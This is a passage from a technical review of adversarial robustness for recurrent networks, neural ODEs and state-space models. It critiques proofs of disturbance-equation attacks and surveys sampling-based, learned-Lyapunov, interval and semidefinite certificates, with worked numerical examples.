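Even in the first row, an attack can succeed if the disturbance is allowed to be large. The neuron with 0.5h contracts at a rate of at least 0.5, but with α = 1 its state still moves from near 0 to 0.68. This deviation is within the contraction bound, which allows up to twice the largest disturbance, or about 0.98.

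### Theorem 3: growth under the disturbance equation

Theorem 3 extends the growth result from the exact fixed point to the disturbance equation. It requires μ(−A) < 0 and Assumption 1, that the vector B(t, e, 0)ᵀe is nonzero whenever e is nonzero. According to the theorem, ‖e‖ then increases steadily once it leaves zero.

The proof compares the actual disturbance with αB(t, e, δ)ᵀe. Their difference is

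δ − Φ(δ) = y + Φ(δ̄) − Φ(δ),

which is at most 1.5‖y‖ in size because Φ is ½-Lipschitz. The disturbance therefore contributes at least

‖Bᵀe‖ (α‖Bᵀe‖ − 1.5‖y‖)

to the growth rate of ½‖e‖². Once the tracking error is small compared with α‖Bᵀe‖, this contribution is positive. Assumption 1 is meant to keep Bᵀe away from zero, and Theorem 2 makes y small.

Assumption 1 is mild when the input has as many components as the state. For a tanh network with a square matrix W, it holds if W has full rank. When the input has fewer components than the state, the equation B(t, e, 0)ᵀe = 0 imposes fewer conditions than e has components, and it has nonzero solutions arbitrarily close to e = 0 if the sensitivity to the input has full rank there. For example, in a network with two state components and W = (1, 0.5), the attacker's one input pushes both components the same way, and it has no immediate effect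 on the length of a deviation for which the two contributions cancel.

All four networks that Deka and colleagues attack have more state components than inputs: 2 versus 1, 56 versus 28, 50 versus 9, and 128 versus 50. Theorem 3 does not cover them if their input sensitivities have full rank. The attacks may still work, because a trajectory may never meet the exceptional directions, or may cross them while A is stretching the deviation.

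Another problem is the order in which the proof chooses its constants. It assumes that by some time t' the deviation has exceeded a size independent of ε, and then chooses ε small enough to make the tracking error negligible. If the trajectories start together, Theorem 2 rules out such a deviation for small ε. The target is zero at the start, so the disturbance falls almost to zero within a time of order ε, and the deviation at any fixed t' is at most a constant multiple of ε. Reducing ε to improve the tracking therefore also weakens the initial push.

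The neuron with 0.5h and α = 1 does not satisfy μ(−A) < 0, but it illustrates the size of this effect. With ε = 0.01, an initial disturbance of 0.5 takes about 6 units of time to produce a deviation of 0.1. An initial disturbance of 0.01 takes about 14 units, and at t = 10 the deviation is only about 0.014. One can repair this part of the proof by applying a constant disturbance that moves the state, holding it for a fixed time, and then switching to the disturbance equation. The size of the deviation at the switch then does not depend on ε.

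The proof also assumes that the fixed-point disturbance has a positive minimum size over all later times and all deviations above some size. Assumption 1 makes each disturbance's size positive but allows these sizes to approach zero. For example, B tends to zero if a growing clean input drives tanh ever further into its flat part. A finite stopping time and a bounded state region remove this difficulty, because a continuous positive function has a positive minimum on a closed, bounded set.

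### The upper bound on the deviation

Deka and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the deviation e, which could in principle support a certificate. However, the derivation goes from aᵀe, a weighted sum of the deviation's components, to the norm of e. This step is invalid because no multiple of aᵀe bounds ‖e‖ in general. For example, if a = (1, 1) and e = (1, −1), the sum is zero but the norm is √2.

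A weighted sum is still natural to consider, because if a is the difference between two classes' readout weights, aᵀe is exactly the change in the gap between their scores. But its rate of change, aᵀA e + aᵀBδ, depends on the whole of e, so the sum's own value is not enough to bound it over time. For example, suppose there is no disturbance, a = (1, 1), and A is diagonal with entries −1 and −3. The deviation (1, −1) initially leaves the score gap unchanged. Its second component then decays faster than its first, so the change in the gap rises from zero to about 0.385 before it fades.

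The repair is to apply Grönwall's inequality to e directly and return to the weighted sum only at the end, through

|aᵀe(t)| ≤ ‖a‖ ‖e(t)‖.

The resulting bound holds for every disturbance of limited size, whether or not it comes from the disturbance equation. In a contracting network, the matrix-measure bound can replace Grönwall's.

The matrix measure also gives a condition under which the disturbance equation cannot sustain an attack. If ‖B‖ ≤ b, the fixed point has length at most αb‖e‖, so the actual disturbance has length at most αb‖e‖ + ‖y‖. In a network with μ(A) ≤ −c,

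d/dt ‖e‖ ≤ −(c − αb²) ‖e‖ + b‖y‖.

If αb² is less than c, contraction outweighs the feedback from the attack, and the deviation eventually falls below any value greater than 2εbM/(c − αb²). For the two-component tanh network from the earlier sections, c is 0.579 and b² is 1.25, so the deviation shrinks to order ε under every attack of this form with α below about 0.46. For the single neuron the threshold is α = 0.5, which agrees with the behaviour at α = 0.4 and α = 1.

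The fact that an attack fades in this way does not certify robustness to other disturbances. The neuron with α = 0.4 returns to rest under the disturbance equation, but a constant disturbance of 0.1 moves the neuron's state to about 0.195 and holds it there. If the decision boundary lies at 0.15, the constant disturbance changes the label.

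## What simulations from many initial conditions show

Deka and colleagues checked their "global" bound on the tracking error by running the disturbance equation from 1,000 random starting values. Every resulting disturbance changed the network's label. This supports the claim that the attack works from almost any starting value, but it is evidence against the classifier's robustness.

### The 1,000 starts

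The network was the two-state sine-wave classifier, a gated recurrent unit (GRU) with a test accuracy of about 97%. Class 0 contains waves with a period between 5 and 6, and class 1 contains waves with any other period up to 100. Each input has 100 samples taken 0.1 apart, so it covers at most two full periods of a class 0 wave.

Deka and colleagues attacked one class 0 signal. They first ran the disturbance equation from zero, which raised the network's confidence in the wrong class from about 5% to over 99%. They then drew 1,000 other starting values uniformly from (−1, 1) and compared the solutions with the one that started at zero.

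A single successful disturbance proves that this signal's label is not robust to disturbances of that size. The other runs show that the attack's success depends little on where it starts, but they add no information about other signals. They also mix disturbances of different sizes. The paper's gradient attack on the same task limits the disturbance to 0.15, and about 85% of the random starts exceed that limit at the first instant.

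The test is also a weak check of the theorem because it measures the gap between two disturbances, while the theorem concerns the gap between a disturbance and its target. Deka and colleagues compare a disturbance with its target only for the zero start. When both trajectories start together, the target is initially zero, so the initial tracking error equals the disturbance's starting value, which is below 1 in every run. The experiment never tries larger initial errors, for which the preprint's proof breaks down.

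### What moves the zero start?

Zero deviation with zero disturbance is an equilibrium of the coupled equations, so if the two trajectories start together and the disturbance starts at zero, it should stay at zero. Yet the solution that started with zero disturbance changed the label, so something outside the equations must have moved the disturbance away from zero. The preprint does not explain what caused this.

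Rounding error is an unlikely cause. Identical calculations round identically, and even a gap of 10⁻¹⁶ would have to grow by about 41% at each of the 100 steps to reach 0.1. The code may have displaced the state slightly at the start or used a different direction for the disturbance. The existence proof for the fixed point allows any bounded vector in place of the deviation e, and the gradient of a class score, for example, would start the attack immediately.

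Near the equilibrium, reversing the signs of a small deviation and its disturbance gives another approximate solution, so starts of 0.01 and −0.01 should first push the state in opposite directions. The two classes meet along a straight line in the state space, and exactly opposite deviations cannot both cross it. But random starts of both signs changed the label. This suggests that something else pushed the state in the same direction in all the runs, although the network's nonlinearity could also have turned the trajectories towards the same side.

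### What a thousand draws prove

Suppose the attack fails from a fraction p of starting values. The probability that 1,000 independent draws all succeed is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. The attack's failure rate in this experiment is therefore below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence, for this signal and starting values drawn uniformly from (−1, 1). In general, n draws without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/n, so a limit of one in a million requires about 3 million draws.

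A low failure rate does not show that the attack always succeeds. Under the equations as written, the attack fails from an initial condition of zero, but a uniform draw has no chance of being exactly zero. The attack would also fail from initial conditions very close to zero, because the deviation would not have time to grow before the signal ends. If the failures fill an interval from −a to a, the probability of drawing from that interval is a, and the experiment shows only that a is probably below 0.003.

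Missing a small set of failures matters much more when the draws are meant to show that a classifier is robust. Suppose a classifier adds up 100 samples and uses the sign of the total as the label. The clean total is 7.4, and an attacker may change each sample by up to 0.15. If we test the classifier by randomly shifting every sample up or down by 0.15, the label changes only if at least 75 of the shifts are downwards. The probability of that is about 3 in 10 million, so 1,000 random tests would almost certainly find nothing. But the attacker can choose the disturbance, however rare it is under random sampling, and lowering every sample by 0.075, half the permitted amount, is enough to change the label.

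### Accuracy under the attack

Deka and colleagues also varied the inputs, testing 1,000 random signals from each class of sine wave. Class 0 signals were easier to attack. This may be because class 0 is a narrow band of periods with class 1 on both sides.

For handwritten digits they used a recurrent network with 56 state components and trained it on 55,000 MNIST images. They then attacked the 10,000 test images, with the following results:

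| Largest change to a pixel | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 61.34% |
| 0.1 | 29.76% |
| 0.2 | 12.83% |
| 0.3 | 10.29% |

The last figure is roughly what random guessing among ten digits would achieve. These 2020 results describe one network under one early attack, so they are mainly of historical interest.

The 61.34% accuracy is uncertain for two reasons. First, it was measured on a sample of 10,000 test images, so accuracy on new images of the same kind, under the same attack, should be within about one percentage point of it. Second, the search may miss disturbances that cause misclassification, however many images are tested, so 61.34% is only an upper bound on the share of these images that are correctly classified and robust.

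The same caution applies to the network that recognises human activities from motion sensors, with a clean accuracy of 93.41%. In a sample of correctly classified signals, the attack changed the label of every "sitting" and "standing" signal but only 20.97% of the "laying" signals. The remaining "laying" signals may be robust, or this attack may be poorly suited to them. For a film-review classifier with 82.7% accuracy, Deka and colleagues give two successful examples but no success rate.

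### Turning samples into a proof

We can use samples to prove a statement about every point in a region if we also know a limit on how quickly the tested quantity can change. Let g be a function we want to show is positive, such as the correct class's lead over the other classes. Suppose g has Lipschitz constant L and every point of the region lies within a distance r of some sample. If g exceeds Lr at every sample, it is positive throughout the region.

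For example, the system x' = x − x³ contracts on the interval from 0.8 to 1.2 if the derivative of its right-hand side, 1 − 3x², is negative there. This derivative is −1.43 at x = 0.9 and −2.63 at x = 1.1, and every point of the interval lies within 0.1 of one of these samples. The derivative has a Lipschitz constant of 7.2 on the interval, so it is at most −1.43 + 0.72 = −0.71 throughout. The two samples and the Lipschitz constant therefore prove contraction at a rate of at least 0.71, compared with the exact rate of 0.92.

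The sine-wave experiment starts from a single number, so a grid is feasible there too. With 1,000 evenly spaced starts, every value in (−1, 1) is within 0.001 of one of them. Random draws cover the interval less well, typically leaving a largest gap of about 0.015. A confidence of 99% in the wrong class corresponds to a score lead of 4.6. If every grid point reached that lead, proving that the attack always succeeds would still require the lead to change by less than 4,600 per unit of the starting value. No such limit can hold under the equations as written because the attack fails from zero, a failure that the grid method exposes and random sampling misses.

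The number of simulations needed to cover the initial conditions grows exponentially with dimension. Covering a d-dimensional cube of side 2 to within r in the infinity-norm takes at least (1/r)ᵈ points. An initial disturbance to the MNIST network has 28 components, so the spacing that took 1,000 points for the sine-wave network would take 1,000²⁸, or 10⁸⁴. Covering the whole disturbance would take even more, since just two grid values for each of the 784 pixels give about 10²³⁶ combinations.

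At the other extreme, the grid can contain only the clean input, in which case the distance r is the largest permitted disturbance and the test becomes the margin certificate from earlier. Adding points allows a looser Lipschitz constant, but in high dimensions even a modest improvement takes too many points. A practical proof for a large network must therefore use the network's structure.

### Certificates learned from trajectories

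Instead of testing for failures directly, one can use simulated trajectories to learn a function that demonstrates stability. Zhang and colleagues study this for an unknown system x' = f(x), building on earlier work by Boffi and colleagues. They observe n trajectories from random starts and look for a Lyapunov function V that satisfies

dV/dt + ηV ≤ 0

along all of them, where η > 0 is the required decay rate. The training condition is stricter, with −τ in place of zero for some τ > 0, to leave room for trajectories that the training did not include. The generalisation error is the probability that the inequality fails somewhere along the trajectory from a new random start.

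Zhang and colleagues note that for a high-dimensional system, getting this probability below 1% takes tens of thousands of trajectories. In practice these have to come from a simulator, so V must also work for a real system that differs from it. They represent the difference by two kinds of adversary:

- A norm-bounded adversary adds a disturbance of size at most ε to the state's rate of change. This can represent noise.
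- A "Lipschitz" adversary adds a disturbance of size at most ε‖x‖, which shrinks as the state approaches the origin. This can represent an error in the model.

For each initial state, V must now satisfy the inequality along every trajectory the adversary can produce. Persistent noise can keep the state from settling exactly at the origin, so Zhang and colleagues replace the zero on the right side of the inequality with an allowance ν ≥ 0. The state then only has to approach a region around the origin.

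With probability at least 1 − q over the training starts, the generalisation error is at most

K [(log³n/τ²) R² + log(log(M/τ)/q)/n].

Here M bounds the size of the left-hand side of the inequality for V, minus ν, over all the trajectories, and K is a universal constant. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class of permitted functions can fit random plus and minus signs on n starts. A class that can fit noise needs more data before success on the training set is good evidence of success on new starts. For a class with k parameters, R is typically proportional to √(k/n), so the error falls roughly as k/n. Zhang and colleagues do not give a value for K, so their result describes how the error shrinks but cannot be used to calculate it for a particular experiment.

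The main theorem shows that the adversary adds little to R if the undisturbed system is incrementally input-to-state stable. A norm-bounded adversary can then move the trajectory by at most γε/ρ, where ρ is the decay rate and γ the gain. This limits how much the disturbance can change the inequality that V must satisfy, so R increases by at most a constant divided by √n. For a class with 600 parameters, the increase would be about 1/24 of the original R if the constants were similar. The result for the Lipschitz adversary also requires γε < ρ, which keeps the effect of the disturbance smaller than the system's own convergence rate.

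The theorem has demanding assumptions. The system must be stable and its state fully observable, the initial conditions used for training must be independent draws from the same distribution as the new ones, and some function in the class must satisfy the stricter condition on all the training trajectories. Anyone who already knows γ and ρ can use the bound γε/ρ without learning V.

Such a guarantee accounts for the worst disturbance from each initial condition, but only for initial conditions chosen at random. Even where it holds, it shows that the state approaches the origin, which does not establish a label.

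### The pendulum experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a damped pendulum. They simulated 1,000 trajectories for 8 units of time, with initial angles and speeds between −2 and 2, and trained a neural network to represent V with η = 0.4. This requirement is mild, because the pendulum's swings decay at rate 1 near rest and η = 0.4 requires the equivalent of 0.2.

The robust version alternated between training V and simulating new trajectories with a disturbance in the direction that increases V fastest. This greedy disturbance may not be the worst one over a whole trajectory, so the training does not establish the worst-case condition that the theorem requires.

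They then compared the two versions of V on 1,000 new starts under each of four changes:

1. a disturbance that pushed the state in the direction that increased the robust V fastest;
2. a disturbance that pushed the state away from the origin;
3. a linear approximation of the pendulum in place of the full equation;
4. a pendulum with 10% more mass and length.

At η = 0.4, under all four changes, the ordinary V failed the condition on every trajectory and the robust V satisfied it on every trajectory. The heavier, longer pendulum was a harder test than the disturbance used in training, because its swings near rest decay at a rate of only about 0.75. That pendulum still comes to rest, so the ordinary V failed to certify a stable system.

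The robust V had no failures in 1,000 draws, so its failure rate is below about 0.3% for each change, at 95% confidence. That limit applies to these four changes and this distribution of initial conditions. The check covered 160 points along each trajectory.

### A learned function for pairs of trajectories

Basu, Dey and Jagtap (2025), in *Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems*, combine learning with a grid to seek a guarantee for every start. They consider a system x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) whose equation is unknown but which they can run from any chosen state and input. A neural network V takes two states, x and x̂, and must meet two conditions:

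- V lies between two increasing functions of the distance |x − x̂|, both of which are zero at zero.
- At each step, V falls by at least an amount that grows with |x − x̂|, except for an allowance that grows with the difference between the inputs, |u − û|.

Together these conditions imply incremental input-to-state stability. Basu and colleagues write each inequality as a quantity that must not exceed zero, and call its largest value over the sampled states and inputs η (unrelated to the decay rate above). If every state and input is within r of a sample, and L bounds how fast these quantities can change, then η + Lr ≤ 0 would prove that the conditions hold everywhere.

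The theorem is logically valid, but nothing can satisfy its condition, because the condition fails when the two states are the same. Their distance is then zero, so the lower bound on V requires −V ≤ η and the upper bound requires V ≤ η. Adding these gives η ≥ 0, so η + Lr is positive whenever L and r are. Basu and colleagues report η = −0.0008 for one example and −0.01 for another, but neither value can hold for all pairs of samples.

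The examples have other problems. The first is

x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.01(−√x(k) + u(k)),

with x and u between 0 and 0.5. The slope of the square root is unbounded near zero, so the Lipschitz constant that the proof needs does not exist. With u = 0, a state between 0 and 0.0001 even becomes negative at the next step, where the square root has no real value. The grid, with r = 0.000177, is too coarse to be sure of sampling that range.

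In the second example, a DC motor, Basu and colleagues estimate from samples that one step multiplies the gap between two states by at most 0.048. But their equation retains 90% of the motor's current at each step, so the true factor is at least 0.9. Using 0.9 raises Lr from 0.0060 to about 0.0107, which is too large for the reported η of −0.01 even without the flaw in the test. A Lipschitz constant estimated from samples can support a proof only if something else shows that it is an upper bound.

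The motor is nonetheless stable, because its equation shows that, for the stated constants, each step multiplies every gap between trajectories by about 0.9. The first example is also stable if x stays at or above 0.0001 and u at or above 0.01. Each step then shrinks the old gap by at least 0.7% and adds at most 0.01|u − û|, so two trajectories with the same start never get further apart than about 1.41 times the largest difference between their inputs.

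When the equation is known, as it is for a trained network, testing the Jacobian at grid points avoids the flaw. The Jacobian's matrix measure can stay below zero by a fixed amount everywhere, which leaves room for the term Lr. The test also uses one state and one input at a time instead of pairs. For a network with two state components and one input, a grid with 100 values per dimension has 10⁶ points, compared with 10¹² pairs. For the MNIST network, with 56 state components and 28 inputs, the same grid would have 10¹⁶⁸ points.

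## Certificates computed for trained networks

A certificate can cover a range of states and inputs without testing a grid of points. Most verifiers describe all permitted inputs by a simple shape, such as an interval for each number, and compute a larger shape that contains every possible result. This enlargement, called a relaxation, makes the calculation feasible but loosens the bound.

### Neural ODEs with adaptive solvers

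The solver was the main obstacle to computing certificates for neural ODEs. An adaptive solver computes each step with two schemes of different accuracy, estimates the error from the difference between the results, and uses that estimate to set the size of the next step. A slight change to the image can therefore change the step sizes, and a continuous range of images leads to infinitely many sequences of steps.

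Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs*, removed this obstacle with a solver that allows only a few step sizes. If the error estimate is well below the tolerance, the solver multiplies the step size by a fixed factor, such as 2. If the estimate exceeds the tolerance, the solver divides the step size by that factor and repeats the step. Otherwise it keeps the step size.

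The certificate covers every change of at most ε to each pixel. For a given image, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Write the permitted images as one interval per pixel, and carry these intervals through the convolutional layers to the initial state.
2. Take a solver step with intervals in place of numbers. This gives intervals for the new state and for the error estimate.
3. If the error interval allows more than one decision about the step size, follow each of them.
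4. When two sequences reach the same time with the same step size, merge them by taking the smallest intervals that contain both.
5. At the final time, check that the correct class outscores every other class throughout the computed set.

Suppose the solver has to reach time 1 and starts with a step of ½. If the error interval contains the tolerance, the solver may accept the step for some images and move to time ½, but reject it for others and try a step of ¼ from time 0. The number of sequences would grow exponentially with the running time, but with merging, the number of steps to analyse grows roughly with the square of the running time.

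Intervals alone can be too wide, so Zeqiri and colleagues also bound each value by linear functions of earlier values and substitute backwards until only the initial state remains. Sequences that split can then give two upper bounds, p and q, for the same quantity. The method combines them by writing their maximum as p + ReLU(q − p) and applying the usual linear bound for a ReLU. A linear-programming solver gave tighter bounds in up to 75 dimensions but took about 100,000 times as long. One image requires several hundred of these combinations, in up to 512 dimensions.

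The networks had two convolutional layers and one ODE layer, and the experiments ran on a single RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. On the first 1,000 MNIST test images, the mean accuracies over three runs were:

| Training | Clean | Under attack, ε = 0.1 | Certified, ε = 0.1 | Certified, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 23.2% | 0% | 0% |
| On attacked images | 99.2% | 95.4% | 0% | 0% |
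| Certified, for ε = 0.11 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 0.2% |
| Certified, for ε = 0.22 | 91.8% | 88.5% | 86.8% | 79.7% |

Certified training uses the same kind of intervals to compute an upper bound on the loss over all permitted images, and minimises that bound. This narrows the range in which the true robust accuracy can lie. At ε = 0.1, the range is 0% to 95.4% for the network trained on attacked images, but 86.8% to 88.5% for the network in the last row. Certified training lowers clean accuracy by 7 points on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, it lowers clean accuracy from 88.6% to 71.5% and gives a certified accuracy of 55.0% at ε = 0.15.

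Zeqiri and colleagues also attacked the solver by searching for permitted changes to an image that alter its sequence of steps. At ε = 0.1, they succeeded for 98.9% of images after standard training and 65.2% after certified training at ε = 0.22. A proof that assumes the clean and perturbed runs take the same steps would therefore be invalid for most images.

Zeqiri and colleagues also applied the method to forecasts, using hospital records with 35 measurements. When the model predicted 24 hours ahead, they certified for 89.4% of the test records that disturbances of up to 0.1 could not raise the forecast error by more than 10% plus 0.01. The mean error on clean records rose only from 0.512 to 0.537.

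### A safe set for the state

In *FI-ODE*, Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) compute certificates without following trajectories. In their classifier, the image x is a constant parameter of the dynamics, and the state η is a list of n class probabilities that all start at 1/n. The safe set for class y contains all states in which η_y is the largest entry. If the dynamics point into this set everywhere on its boundary, no trajectory can leave it.

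The lead of class y over the next class is zero on the boundary. The certificate requires that, for the clean image, the lead grows there at a rate of at least

ε L_V L_f,

where ε limits the disturbance in the 2-norm, L_V is the sensitivity of the lead to the state, and L_f is the sensitivity of the dynamics to the image. A disturbance can reduce the growth rate by at most this amount, so it cannot make the lead negative. Here L_V is √2, and orthogonal layers keep L_f at 1, so ε = 0.1 requires a growth rate of about 0.14. Every run starts on the boundary, with all classes tied, and a rate strictly above the limit gives the correct class the lead at once. The condition applies to each boundary state separately, so the proof has no time limit and even covers a disturbance that changes during the run. It concerns the differential equation, however, and leaves the solver's error to a separate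 argument.

Huang and colleagues check the whole boundary by testing the condition at each point of a grid with spacing 1/N, then using the sensitivity to the state to extend the check to the points in between. The grid is feasible because it covers ten class probabilities rather than hundreds of pixels. But the boundary for ten classes still has eight dimensions, so doubling N multiplies the number of points by about 256. Each test image also needs its own check.

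On MNIST, clean accuracy was 99.35%, and certified accuracy was 95.75% at a 2-norm of 0.1 and 81.65% at 0.2. These figures are not comparable with those of Zeqiri and colleagues, whose limit of 0.1 per pixel allows disturbances with a 2-norm of up to 2.8. On the colour images of CIFAR-10, the 2-norm limit was 0.141. A disturbance of that size, spread evenly over all 3,072 colour values, changes each by about 0.0025, which is less than one step on the 256-level brightness scale.

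| CIFAR-10 model | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| No Lyapunov training | 69.05% | 16.81% |
| LyaNet with limited sensitivity | 73.15% | 41.43% |
| LyaNet with the new sampling, sensitivity not limited | 82.83% | 0% |
| Complete method | 78.34% | 42.27% |

The model with the highest clean accuracy also has the highest accuracy under attack, 74.81%, but it has no certified images. Concentrating the training samples on the safe set raises the clean accuracy of LyaNet with limited sensitivity by about 5 points, but raises its certified accuracy by less than 1 point.

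### Recurrent networks and errors in the initial state

RNN-SDP, the method of Hamelbeck and Schiffer, computes one Lipschitz constant for a whole recurrent network. It first unrolls the network over N steps, which turns it into a feed-forward network with N identical layers. The disturbance may change all N inputs and the initial state, and the method looks for a small L such that

‖Δy(N)‖ ≤ L ‖(Δx(1), …, Δx(N), Δh(0))‖

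for every pair of input sequences and initial states, in the 2-norm.

The proof uses only one property of the activation function: its average slope between any two points lies between 0 and 1. If the argument changes by Δv and the output by Δφ, then Δφ(Δφ − Δv) ≤ 0. For a single neuron φ = tanh(wx), this is enough to bound the output, because

Δφ² − w²Δx² = 2Δφ(Δφ − wΔx) − (Δφ − wΔx)².

Neither term on the right can be positive, so |Δφ| ≤ |w| |Δx|. The proof works because the slope inequality is multiplied by 2. A network has one slope inequality for each neuron at each step, and semidefinite programming can find the multipliers that give the smallest provable L. A semidefinite program minimises a linear quantity while requiring that no eigenvalue of a matrix has the wrong sign, and standard solvers can find its global optimum.

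Hamelbeck and Schiffer tested the method on 100 networks that predict the water levels in a simulated system of three tanks. To estimate how loose the certified constant was, they used gradient ascent to search for the pair of inputs with the largest ratio of output change to input change. The constant was less than 1% above the largest ratio found for one step, and about 30% above it for long sequences. It may be tighter than these figures suggest, since the search may have missed the worst pair. Ten million random pairs gave much lower ratios than the search, and the gap widened as the sequences grew longer.

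The bound was largest for the shortest sequences, fell as the length increased to roughly ten steps, and then levelled off. In a short sequence, an error in the initial state strongly affects the output and adds to the effect of disturbed inputs. The effect of the initial error fades in a long sequence because training kept the norm of the recurrent weights below 1. In the worst pair of 100-step sequences that the search found, the two sequences were identical until near the end.

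If someone ran one of these networks from many initial states and compared the outputs after 100 steps, they would find almost no difference, even though the network is sensitive to its initial state over a few steps. This agreement would not limit the effect of a disturbance in the last few inputs, and that effect determines the sensitivity over long sequences.

Water levels have no class labels, so the experiment gives no certified accuracy. For a classifier, one could apply the method to the gap between two class scores and divide the margin by L. Because L holds for every input, ten classes would need only 45 programs for an entire test set, one for each pair of classes. Each program could be large, though, because its matrix has a row for every input and state value at every step. A network with 28 inputs and 56 state components that reads 28 image rows would need 2,408 rows.

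A 2-norm over the whole sequence also gives a loose bound when disturbances are limited at each step. For example, in the system x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + u(k), disturbances of at most 0.05 at each of 100 steps can have a combined 2-norm of 0.5. The best constant for bounding the deviation by this norm is about 1.155, which gives a bound of 0.58, although the deviation never exceeds 0.1.

### Linear state-space models

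A state-space model is a recurrent network with a linear state update,

x(k) = A x(k−1) + B u(k), s(k) = C x(k) + D u(k),

where s is the score. Larger models, such as S4, stack many of these recurrences with nonlinear layers between them. After a disturbance at the first step, each later step multiplies the resulting deviation by A. Suppose the deviation starts at 0.01. If the norm of A is 0.9, at most 0.01 × 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0000003, remains after 100 further steps. If the norm is 1.1, the limit is 0.01 × 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 138. These limits are exact when the state is a single number and A is 0.9 or 1.1. With more components, the deviation may be much smaller than the norm allows.

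Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, compute the exact worst case for a simplified forecaster. It has one encoder layer and one decoder layer, with the nonlinear parts replaced by the identity, so the forecast for an input u is Hu, where H is a single matrix. The largest change that a disturbance with a 2-norm of at most 1 can make to the forecast is the largest singular value of H, and the corresponding singular vector is the worst disturbance. A singular value decomposition of H gives both.

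H contains powers of the encoder's and decoder's transition matrices, and the highest power grows with the length of the input. If either matrix has an eigenvalue with magnitude above 1, the bound can grow exponentially with input length, but in a stable model it does not. Anand and Pappas's experiment only weakly supports this explanation. The error grew with input length, but the encoder's largest eigenvalue in those runs was between 0.87 and 0.93, so the encoder cannot have been the unstable part. The analysis applies to forecasts and does not certify labels.

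*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) certifies labels for a small classifier of toxic comments. Each word enters as an embedding, a list of 32 numbers, and the state has 8 components. The disturbance may change every number in every embedding by up to δ. The algorithm keeps a lower and an upper limit for each state component and updates them at each step, swapping the limits wherever an entry of A is negative. It certifies the label if the final interval for the score lies entirely on the correct side of zero. This takes only a few times as much arithmetic as running the classifier.

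During training, a penalty applies whenever the infinity-norm of A exceeds 1. It brought the norm down from 1.091 to 0.999. If a disturbance adds up to 1 to the deviation at every step, the norms alone allow a total of about 2,900 after 64 steps without the penalty, but only 62 with it. On 600 held-out comments of up to 64 words, the certified shares were:

| Limit δ | With the penalty | Without it |
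|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 59.2% | 41.0% |
| 0.0005 | 36.9% | 9.7% |
| 0.001 | 25.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.002 | 12.7% | 0% |

These are shares of the correctly classified comments, so certified accuracy over all comments is lower. Clean accuracy changed little as the penalty increased. Thapliyal gives a standard deviation of 0.24 over three training runs for the 59.2% figure. If this means 24 percentage points, as the discussion of variation between runs suggests, it is larger than the 18.2-point difference between 41.0% and 59.2%.

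Small margins also limit certification. The mean score of correctly classified toxic comments was 0.14, while at δ = 0.001 most score intervals extended 0.11 to 0.18 on either side of the clean score. Stronger contraction would narrow the intervals, but a classifier with larger margins could certify more comments without it.

### Selective models

In Mamba and other selective models, the input also determines how much of the old state to keep. A disturbance can therefore change the transition itself. Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, analyse one component of such a model,

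h(k) = a(k) h(k−1) + (1 − a(k)) r(k), with a(k) = exp(−λΔ(k)).

Each step moves the state part of the way towards a target r(k). The network computes both the target and the step size Δ(k) from the input, while λ > 0 is fixed. If Δ(k) can be arbitrarily small, a(k) can be arbitrarily close to 1. Then no fixed contraction rate holds at every step, so the earlier bound on the deviation, which has that rate in its denominator, is useless.

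Humphries and Midgley solve this by comparing step sizes through their ratio. Suppose that the clean and perturbed step sizes differ by a factor of at most e^ρ, the targets differ by at most η, and the perturbed targets never exceed M in size. The two values of a(k) then differ by at most (e^ρ − 1)(1 − a(k)). With E = η + 2M(e^ρ − 1), the gap between the runs satisfies

gap(k) ≤ a(k) gap(k−1) + (1 − a(k)) E.

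The right-hand side is a weighted average of the old gap and E, so two runs that start at the same point in [−M, M] never get further apart than E, however long they are. A step that barely contracts the old gap also adds very little new deviation.

For M = 1, η = 0 and ρ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.0201. Humphries and Midgley construct two runs whose gap approaches 0.01, so the bound is at most about twice the best possible bound. An earlier analysis by Cao and colleagues uses the difference between step sizes instead of their ratio. Its bound grows linearly with length unless the step sizes have a positive minimum.

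Humphries and Midgley combine the result with sensitivity bounds for the other operations in a Mamba block to certify the complete block. The certificate holds for every input to the block because normalisation at the entrance limits the size of the values inside. It assumes exact arithmetic, since the computation does not round its limits outwards. Humphries and Midgley applied the certificate to two small models that predict price changes from one day of stock-market order data. With step sizes restricted to a fixed range, the version based on differences was tighter than the new certificate for only the first 8 steps and about 540 times looser at 5,000 steps. But even the new certificates were 300,000 to 3 million times larger than the changes that gradient attacks found. There were no labels to certify, and a bound this loose would be unlikely to certify any.

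### Where the looseness comes from

How can a bound that is tight to within a factor of 2 for one component be so loose for the block? The calculation assumes the worst input separately at each stage, although no single input may be the worst for all of them. Humphries and Midgley compared the certified change after each stage with the largest change that random disturbances produced there. For the first block of the model with restricted step sizes, the ratios were:

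| Point in the block | Certified change divided by observed change |
|---|---|
| Input to the recurrence | 8.2 |
| Target r(k) | 537 |
| State h(k) | 15,400 |
| Readout | 324,000 |
| Block output | 46.5 million |

These ratios overstate the looseness because random disturbances rarely come close to the worst case, but they show how the looseness multiplies from stage to stage. Much of the looseness disappears if the calculation starts from a known clean input. For disturbances of up to 0.0001, such a local bound was at most 12.7 times the change found by attacks. A local bound is enough to certify the label of one input, but a claim about every possible input requires the much looser global bound.

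Ignoring the dependence between quantities can even turn contraction into growth. For x' = −x, an Euler step of length 0.1 computes x + 0.1 × (−x), which equals 0.9x. If x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent and adds their limits, giving an interval from −1.1 to 1.1. After 100 steps, the bound on a deviation has grown 13,781-fold, while the true deviation has shrunk to 0.00003 of its initial size. Like Grönwall's inequality, this calculation ignores the minus sign. The linear bounds of Zeqiri and colleagues can avoid the error because backward substitution combines x and −0.1x before inserting any limits.

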